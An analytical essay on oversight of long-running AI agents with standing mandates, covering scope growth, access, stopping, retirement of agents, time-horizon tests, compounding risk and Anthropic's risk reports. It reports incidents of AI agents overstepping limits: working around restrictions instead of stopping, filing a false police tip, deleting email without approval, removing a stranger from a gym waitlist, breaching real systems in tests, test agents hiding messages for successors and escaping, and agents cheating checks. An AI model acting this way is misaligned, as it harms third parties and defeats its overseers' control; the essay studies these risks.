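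### Are widenings seldom reversed?

Granting an agent access brings an immediate benefit, but removing it takes a few minutes and prevents a harm that may never happen, so old grants tend to stay. They can also become unsuitable without anyone noticing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent doesn't change. For example, the code it is allowed to edit could start to handle payments. The paper argues that organisations need a process for reducing authority as well as extending it.

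Claude Code's longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, which seems to be a counterexample. Anthropic suggests that an influx of new users contributed, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves users taking back authority, so the decline is weak evidence about whether people reverse their decisions.

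Companies have pulled back more clearly after things went wrong. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This shows that a company can quickly narrow an AI's access once it notices a problem, but the suspension applied to Anthropic's own tests rather than customers' agents. Users whose agents have caused no visible trouble have no similar incident to make them reconsider how much access they give.

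Automatic expiry is a better answer to this part of the argument because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing that an agent's scope has widened. Claude Code's recurring loops end after seven days, while its cloud routines continue until someone cancels them. Whether a wider scope persists is therefore partly a design choice, and companies have so far used both designs, sometimes within the same product.

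### Mandates that arrive whole

OpenClaw offered wide settings from its first release, and someone who sets up a dot in December 2026 can give it continuing responsibilities in a single sitting, without first widening its role in small steps. The user has granted the whole mandate, though perhaps without thinking much about what it includes. The agent's role can still widen gradually within that mandate as the user adds logins and the agent's memory grows.

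The three premises therefore describe one of two routes to a standing mandate, and the direct route has become much easier since the premises first seemed plausible. Nobody can yet count how many agents took each route, because incident reports rarely record approval requirements, persistence or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough to compare, as Wang and colleagues found in their incident study.

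A standing mandate may also cover very little. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from early 2026 or before on scales of one to ten. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk, and about 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible. These are a model's estimates, and some of the calls may have been simulations. Still, the ratings suggest that agents acting on their own often do fairly harmless work, at least among Anthropic's customers at that time.

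### Why agents get more scope

Even if agents do gain scope over time, the three premises don't explain why. Five explanations are common, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scope jumps when a better model comes out | Always-on agents returned as models improved, but Claude Code's longest turns rose smoothly |
| Trust gained by use | Experienced users grant more than beginners, even with the same model | Auto-approval rises with experience, though sceptics may have stopped using the product |
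| Competition | Rival companies release similar features within a short time | Meta launched Muse a few weeks before OpenAI launched dots |
| Falling cost | Long and unattended runs spread as they get cheaper | Costs fell most on long coding jobs, and dots reached a $20 plan |
| Changed defaults | Scope jumps on the day of the change, mostly among people who never adjust settings | Auto mode became the default on three plans in August 2026 |

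Organisations with access to similar models give them very different amounts of authority, so capability can't be the whole explanation. One organisation in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* lets agents help write requirements, code and tests, and analyse legal documents, while others permit only code completion. The risks organisations face and the rules they follow evidently matter as well.

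The causes also reinforce each other. A cheaper model makes it affordable to leave an agent running, a competitor's launch gives the company a reason to offer that option, and a new default turns it on for people who never asked for it. Gwern's arithmetic connects capability to the other causes, because when a model works faster, each human check takes up a larger share of the total time.

Defaults are the easiest of the five to test. When auto mode became the default on other plans, Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so Anthropic could compare how turn lengths changed in the two groups over the following weeks. A sudden increase only on the plans with the new default would be strong evidence that the setting mattered, since both groups had access to the same product and their habits would be unlikely to diverge on that exact date.

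### What the deployment overhang establishes

Anthropic's idea of a deployment overhang includes a claim about why the longest turns grew longer. Their length rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that capability alone drove the increase. It suggests that experienced users were also building trust, trying more ambitious tasks and benefiting from improvements to the product.

But better models can also produce a smooth rise, because users don't all switch on release day and they need time to discover what a new model can do. Turn length can also hide growth in delegation when models get faster. If a new model works twice as fast and people give it jobs twice as large, turns stay the same length.

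Another problem is that the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic thinks a change in users and projects probably shortened the longest turns after mid-January. An earlier change could equally have lengthened them in the preceding months, for instance if people spent the holidays on large hobby projects.

Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic takes this as further evidence of an overhang, but it fits the capability explanation at least as well, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections even if its users trust it no more.

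What a model can "handle" is also somewhat ambiguous. METR's five-hour estimate is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds only half the time, in tests with no real-world consequences. A developer who won't leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time isn't obviously giving it less autonomy than it can use. For tasks where errors have serious consequences, the useful limit could be far shorter and the overhang smaller.

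An experiment could separate trust from capability. A company could randomly give some users a new model and leave others on the old one, with the same scaffolding, then follow both groups for several months. If delegation increased at the same rate in both groups, growing trust would be the likelier cause, whereas if it increased more in the group with the new model, capability would be. The company would need to measure the size of the jobs as well as the length of the turns, because the two models differ in speed.

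Even a confirmed overhang would not explain the step to standing mandates. Anthropic's turn lengths come from interactive sessions, so they measure how long people let an agent work on something they have asked for. Someone willing to wait 45 minutes for a bug fix may not be willing to let the agent decide which bugs matter.

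## What oversight of a running agent assumes

Someone who waits 45 minutes for an agent to fix a bug can watch it work, read the result and close the session. For a single task, that was usually enough oversight because five conditions held by default: the person who asked was present, the work produced something to review, the agent could reach little beyond the job, it stopped when it finished or got stuck, and closing the session ended its work.

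Each of the five assumptions can fail under a standing mandate. Several also failed in 2026 under quite narrow tasks, so the breadth of the mandate can't be the whole explanation. Carelessly granted access or the model's own conduct may also cause an incident. Narrowing the mandate does little to stop a model from working around a restriction to finish a small job.

### The person who asked is present

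A coding agent that hands control back after every request has its user nearby, almost by definition. The user can answer a question, refuse a step or notice that the agent has opened the wrong program, and nobody knows better what the request meant. The nightly bug fix runs at 2 a.m. with no such person present. If it goes wrong at 2:10 and the developer starts work at 9, the agent can keep running for nearly seven hours before the developer notices.

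Organisations with security staff don't seem much faster. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, 58% of respondents said that detecting and responding to an incident took five hours or longer (*AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control*, 2026). In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. The most common answer, given by 38%, was that a person must approve the action, which depends on somebody being available. Another 24% said the action must be logged, and only 11% said software blocks it automatically.

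In one of the best-known failures, Summer Yue was watching when her OpenClaw agent began deleting email without the approval she had told it to wait for. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent (TechBriefly, 2026).

Accounts of the damage differ, though they all go back to Yue's own posts. TechBriefly gives the usual figure of more than 200 deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue describes watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox", so it very probably did delete some emails.

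The main cause was the agent's conduct, and the most likely explanation for that is a fault in how the scaffolding shortened the conversation. A wide mandate wasn't to blame, since Yue had asked only for suggestions. The agent could delete things, which it didn't need to do to make suggestions, but her instruction to wait implies that she meant it to delete them once she had approved. Being present would have helped Yue only if she had also had a stop control that worked from where she was.

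A defender of standing agents can reply that people delegate work so that they don't have to be there while it is done. A manager who had to sit beside every employee would have little reason to employ them. Having a person present was also less of a safeguard than it seemed, because people so readily approve permission prompts. And an agent can wait for its principal, as Claude Code's scheduled runs now sometimes do.

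Waiting for approval works well for the nightly bug fix, where a pause delays the work by one night. It works badly for an agent that responds to alarms from a live system, because the team set that agent up to act before the engineer wakes. An agent that must ask before every serious repair is little more useful than the alarm, but if it can proceed without asking, no one oversees the repairs that matter most.

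### There is a finished output to review

GitHub's coding agent finishes with a draft pull request, which a reviewer can compare with the issue that prompted it. An agent told to "keep this codebase healthy" never produces a final version to review. It might make forty changes in a month, each defensible, without anyone asking whether the code needed that many.

A finished result can hide how the agent got there. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and others, who found that users often regretted delegating when an agent exceeded its authorisation, even though they rated the final output as successful. A reviewer who looked only at the output would have approved that work.

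Some of an agent's effects never appear in its output because they occur in someone else's system. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

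The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The notice came 81 days after the tip was submitted.

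The test's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out forms, which was an oversight, since Claude had live internet access and a form could reach real people. The assignment was also looser than most single tasks because Claude chose what to do on each page. Still, no instruction called for inventing a witness, so Claude's conduct was the main cause.

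If the output isn't enough, reviewers can read the record of the run instead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for security tests in which Claude had got into real outside systems. This first search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, which had taken place in January.

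Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The wider search caught every case that Anthropic already knew about, which is a fairly good result for reading records. It doesn't show how many unknown cases a search might miss, though, and the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company with complete transcripts and a capable model to read them. A business with a dozen agents has far less to read, but it may not keep the transcripts or have any particular reason to look.

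The old safeguard mostly still works for the nightly bug fix, because each run ends in a proposed fix that a developer can reject. It no longer covers whatever else the agent does during a run, such as sending Slack messages or changing tickets.

### Access matches the job

For one task, a user can give an agent access to one folder or log in to one website for it, then end that access when the agent has finished. The user doesn't have to choose the access perfectly, because it doesn't last long. A standing agent keeps its access between jobs, and whoever sets it up has to guess what later jobs will need.

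In the survey with the five-hour figure, 53% of organisations said their agents exceeded their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said they never did. An agent can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions are wider, or if a weakness lets it bypass them. Much of the 53% are probably organisations that gave an agent more access than they meant it to use.

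The Cloud Security Alliance's examples fit this interpretation. In one, a purchasing agent emails a supplier for a quote when it should only suggest suppliers. In another, an agent that resolves support tickets changes settings in the company's cloud console while trying to fix a problem. In both cases, the company had connected a tool that the job as described didn't require. The Alliance also blames vague instructions and long chains of steps, so access isn't the only cause.

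Zenity, which sells security and governance software for AI, commissioned the survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). An estimate based on the incidents themselves would be better, but nobody has a complete list of them.

Anthropic's four security incidents are the clearest cases of mistaken access. All of them occurred in tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. The assignment was narrow, and Anthropic found that the models never departed from the exercise and sometimes tried to stop. The main cause was that people had carelessly given the models access without knowing it.

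The error only partly excuses the models. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the setting wasn't a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. So correct information about its access might not have stopped it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that evaluators asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and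 organisations.

Here the model's conduct was the main cause, because the evaluators had opened an internet connection but hadn't asked the model to do anything online. Both sets of tests used tasks with a definite end and a result that a computer could check, rather than a standing mandate, and both would have counted as tightly scoped on paper.

Security engineers have long recommended giving each job only the access it needs. That would have worked in these tests, since retrieving data from a simulated network doesn't require access to anyone else's computers. The rule is harder to apply to a standing agent, but it still helps. A team that tells an agent to "Keep this codebase healthy" can't predict every file the agent will need, but it can be confident that the agent won't need the payroll system.

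That leaves cases in which the principal granted modest access and the service at the other end allowed much more.

### The agent stops when it is finished or blocked

Obstacles used to give people an extra chance to step in. When an agent hit a login page, a fee or a full waiting list, it told its user that it couldn't continue, and the user decided what to do. These obstacles worked as checks because the models of the time weren't good enough to get past them, though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

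Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude repeatedly failed to stop at such points. It sorts the conduct into four groups: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching webpages. The false tip was one such form. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

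Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less serious than the security incidents. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during mundane tasks, namely web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that the misconduct in its four security incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. The two assessments are compatible because the October conduct was milder, but Claude's habit of getting past barriers evidently isn't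 confined to security tests.

The model's conduct was therefore the main cause in most of these cases, and the tasks were narrow or fairly narrow. Anthropic thinks some would not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so better wording in its own tests can't be the only remedy. It is also changing how it trains its models. Because it can't yet rely on their conduct, it has turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

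A similar incident happened outside a laboratory, in Australia. On 10 August 2026 the broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent, running on an Anthropic model, to book him into a popular gym class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* recounts that the agent found a weakness in the booking software and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. Later, when Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, the agent removed the stranger at the top and told Andrew he was now third.

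Accounts differ on what Andrew requested. Axios writes that he asked the agent to move him up the list. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes an ABC passage in which he asked whether this was possible. If the ABC's wording is right, Andrew asked a question, and the agent found the answer by removing someone from the list. The agent described the removal as a test.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* emphasises that nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. Andrew had given it a narrow task and no authority over other people's bookings. The gym's software allowed the removal, but the agent decided to attempt it, so the agent's conduct was again the main cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, identified the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through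 a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. ASD (2026) advised individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a person approve and monitor their actions, especially where those actions might affect other users.

However, people want agents that persist. Axios notes that in the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, while the person overseeing it contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". An agent that gave up at the first obstacle would be useless for that work and nearly useless for fixing bugs.

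A mathematician whose proof fails can try another idea without anyone objecting, but a fee, a login or a queue exists because somebody decided to restrict something, and bypassing it overrides that decision. An agent needs to persist through difficulties and stop at prohibitions, which is hard because both may reach it as the same kind of error message. People rarely specify which is which in their instructions, since a human assistant would usually know.

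Developers can also enforce the stop from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also responds to aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. The classifier would be a strong check on the security incidents, but it probably wouldn't have caught the false tip, because Claude was allowed to visit the website and used the form normally.

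Users more often meet a less dramatic version of the same failure, in which an agent uses up time and computing power without getting anywhere. Mittal and colleagues call this "unbounded or idle execution" and report that it was among the failures their 73 experienced users had encountered most. It had also received the least research of any failure in their taxonomy. Someone waiting for the result will eventually cancel such a run, but if it is left overnight, it continues until it reaches a limit on time or spending, if anyone has set one.

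### Stopping the agent ends its effects, and someone remembers it exists

When a developer stops an agent halfway through fixing a test, there is little to clean up. The edits are in a separate branch, which the developer can delete. The developer also knows the agent exists, because they started it a few minutes earlier.

Andrew could stop his agent too, but that didn't put the stranger back on the waiting list. When he asked the agent to undo the removal, it said it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The false tip also stayed in the police website's records long after the test run ended. A standing agent has many more chances to leave lasting effects, such as sent messages, changed records, saved notes and timers that start further runs.

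At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its tests had discovered how to leave messages in its systems for later agents to find. Axios reports that the agents exchanged login details and attack methods without human direction. OpenAI's staff wiped the messages without knowing they existed while dealing with a server outage. Within two days the agents had created another channel, and they coordinated more aggressively. They eventually got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

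The agents' conduct was the main cause, although infrastructure that let supposedly separate runs share information made it possible. The campaign could have continued after any single agent ended on schedule, because its successors could read what it had left. The case comes from testing rather than a customer's deployment, and it may be unusual. Anthropic found only single instances of Claude and no attempts at coordination in its own four security incidents. Even so, when OpenAI's staff erased all of the agents' shared information, this delayed the agents by at most two days.

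Stopping an agent also requires someone to know that it exists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents. The figure comes from an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals that the Alliance ran in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

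Twenty-one per cent of 418 is about 88 people. A random sample of 418 would have a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. But people who answer an online survey about agent security aren't a random sample of organisations, and two respondents might work for the same company. A sponsor that sells a remedy also has an interest in which problems the questions cover.

In the Alliance's Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the Alliance survey that Zenity commissioned, published the same month. Differences in the samples or the wording could explain the 18-point gap, and either would be a reason not to rely on the exact size of the 21%.

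In the survey, 59% of respondents said their organisations clearly documented what each agent was for, and 68% said they reviewed permissions, but only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Organisations appear to take much more care over starting agents than over retiring them, and the sponsor's wording alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

Respondents were also overconfident about what they could see. While 68% had high confidence in their view of the agents they ran, 82% had found at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. The Alliance's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but 82% is the share that had already found one. These discoveries make it likely that there are others they haven't found.

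The Alliance calls the result "retirement debt", meaning agents that outlast their purpose and keep their permissions and credentials. In Claude Code, the risk depends on the schedule the developer set. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, a routine scheduled to run once switched itself off afterwards, while a recurring one continued until somebody paused or deleted it. Each routine belonged to one person's account, and teammates couldn't share it. An organisation's owner could turn off routines for everyone, but that would stop the useful ones along with the forgotten one.

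A forgotten agent that runs on a timer keeps acting after its project ends, and it may follow instructions that made sense only for that project. Companies have lived for decades with old user accounts that nobody closed, but those accounts do nothing until someone logs in. A small team without a formal process for retiring agents may still delete them when a project ends, and most idle agents probably do no harm.

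### Responsibility when nobody made the request

A task can usually be traced to the person who requested it. If a developer requests a fix that breaks the login page, colleagues know whom to call. But nobody requested the false tip. Anthropic's staff wrote the instructions for the test, while the model came up with the task, chose to carry it out and wrote the message.

Under Ferreira's rule, answerability runs back through the mandate to the principal. Here that is clearly Anthropic, which also developed the model. In the gym case, the roles were split among several parties. Andrew made the request, OpenClaw's developers wrote the scaffolding, Anthropic supplied the model, and another company sold the gym its faulty software. Engadget reported that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, said he didn't beat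 himself up about it but took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly.

Even when a principal didn't ask for an agent's action and isn't to blame for it, they may have a duty to repair the harm and may be the only one who can start. Andrew could hardly have expected that asking about a waiting list would lead to a stranger losing their place, so blaming him for the removal seems harsh. But once the agent had told him, he was the person best placed to tell the gym.

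One sensible way to divide the blame is by cause. Whoever wrote the mandate would be responsible for its breadth, whoever connected the accounts for the access, and the company that trained the model for conduct that the instructions, reasonably read, didn't call for. The Philadelphia police assigned the last part to the industry, saying that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to prevent false submissions to law enforcement. The division is less clear when causes combine. Yue's agent had a narrow request, the power to delete, and scaffolding that lost an instruction, and removing any one of these might have saved the emails.

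It also requires records that show which cause was at work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly separate what their agents did from what people did. Even when investigators find the agent, they may have to work out whether it misbehaved or did what someone had configured it to do, as the Alliance observes in its article on scope control. Ownership is often unclear as well. A January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, covered in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), found that responsibility for what agents can access and how they log in was scattered across organisations.

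Suppose the developer who told the nightly agent in August to "fix anything else you notice" moves to another team in October. In December the agent rewrites part of the billing code, and the change appears under her name, though she never asked for it. Her successor doesn't know that the agent exists, and her manager never saw the instruction that allowed the change. The company can trace the agent's permission back to her, but when she left, nobody took over deciding whether the agent should still have it.

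## Testing and regulation by stated purpose

Long before the nightly agent rewrote the billing code in December, the company that trained its model had scored the model on set tasks, and the company that sold the agent had stated what it was for. In the European Union, that stated purpose determines many of the legal duties that come with a product. Both the scores and the legal duties depend on someone describing the job in advance, and nobody had described the job of rewriting the billing code.

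### What a time horizon measures

The time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability. METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then gets six independent runs at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success *s* on a task that takes a person time *t* is

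*s* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

Horizons have grown so fast that it has been hard to keep tests long enough to measure them. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

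A horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR explicitly rejects the reading that a developer can leave an agent with a week-long horizon alone for a week. The agent might finish the week's work in a day, or work for a day and get it wrong.

Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the nightly bug fix is similar. A model with a longer time horizon is more likely to get each night's fix right. But because the test runs are separate, they can't reveal problems that build up between nights, such as a saved note that records a one-time approval as a standing rule.

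A 50% success rate is also far too low for unattended work. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The curve through those two points (β is about 0.86) gives a 99% horizon of roughly 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The 12-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust it. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. The smooth curve is least accurate in this range, which includes the 12-minute figure.

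Even the 50% figures are rough. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. But an error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 hours or 92.

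A bigger uncertainty is how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios could be well off, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different capability index and critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratios were several times too high, a large gap would remain.

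Models are also weak at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Time horizons are thus most informative about jobs like "fix this failing test". An agent told to "keep this codebase healthy" also has to decide what is worth doing, and the evidence on how well models do that is scarcer and less favourable.

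### Small risks over many runs

If one run fails seriously with probability *p*, it avoids serious failure with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent runs, those chances multiply, so the probability of at least one serious failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies this to a year of work.

| Chance of serious failure per run | Weekly (52 runs) | Nightly (365 runs) | Hourly (8,760 runs) |
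|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 31% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 41% | 97% | Almost 100% |

An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing on each run will probably go a year without failing if it runs nightly, but almost certainly won't if it runs hourly. The developer can switch from nightly to hourly runs by editing the schedule. This doesn't make the agent worse at its job, so any test of a single run would give the same score as before.

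Pre-release tests can't easily show that a risk is this small. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a serious failure, on tasks that resemble the real job. Six clean runs on one task are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

The formula assumes the runs are independent, which real runs seldom are. Suppose one agent in ten has a faulty setup and fails on 1% of nights, while the other nine never fail. The average risk is still 0.1% a night, but only about 10% of the agents will have a serious failure during the year, rather than 31%. The total number of failures stays the same, but they affect fewer people, with three or four failures for each faulty agent. An owner can't tell from the average which group their agent is in, and a few months without a failure are only weak evidence that it isn't faulty.

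Failures can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to new tasks, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

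Vaid had told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which invites cheating, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a normal workplace. The comparisons between groups are more useful. They suggest that when a team's agents share a record of past work, one bad run raises the risk in the next.

Learning lowers the risk, though less than one might think. A developer who repairs the cause of a serious failure will have fewer later, but the repair comes too late to affect the chance of the first. Only learning from near misses, such as a rejected fix or a blocked command, can lower that chance. If this halved the nightly risk after six months, the chance of a serious failure within the year would fall from 31% to about 24%.

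### From a test score to a nightly risk

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, the kind of number the formula seems to require. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked last of the 20 models, in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

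*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

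The best model's score of 0.8% shouldn't be used to predict cheating over a year of nightly runs. The formula would give a 95% chance of at least one cheat, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to measure a hazard and didn't draw them at random from the jobs people give agents. Many nights may offer no tempting shortcut. A cheat also isn't necessarily a serious failure, since a reviewer may catch a skipped test the next morning.

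The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8% too. If someone's nightly job resembled that scenario, their agent would cheat about every fifth night.

The tracker is useful for choosing between models, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular agent will do. A company could make a better prediction by running the model on the company's past bugs, with the same access and memory the agent will have in deployment. That prediction would hold only until someone gave the agent additional tasks.

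### A safety judgement that rests on weakness

Companies also make broader judgements about whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. Others concern how likely hidden misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

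METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk was low in July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

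The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Under those terms, a critical conclusion is more believable than a favourable one would have been.

A judgement that depends on what a model can't do may not hold for its successor. If horizons really double every 3.6 months, they grew by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December. Horizons don't measure covert ability, but it would be surprising if covert ability stood still while they grew that quickly. The margin can be small. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for the same July models, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

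Someone who assigns a single task picks an existing model that has been tested. A standing agent may outlast several models, and its instructions, memory and access stay in place when the model is replaced. The earlier safety judgement does not cover the new model or, in most cases, its combination with this existing setup.

### What a model provider can see

A provider could make up for weak tests by monitoring how people use its models, but it often can't tell when a model is being used as an agent. A company that builds its own agent keeps the harness on its own computers and sends prompts to the provider's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Each call can contain everything the model needs to produce its next message. The customer's software keeps track of what started the agent, what happened earlier and whether anyone is watching, so the provider doesn't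 need that information.

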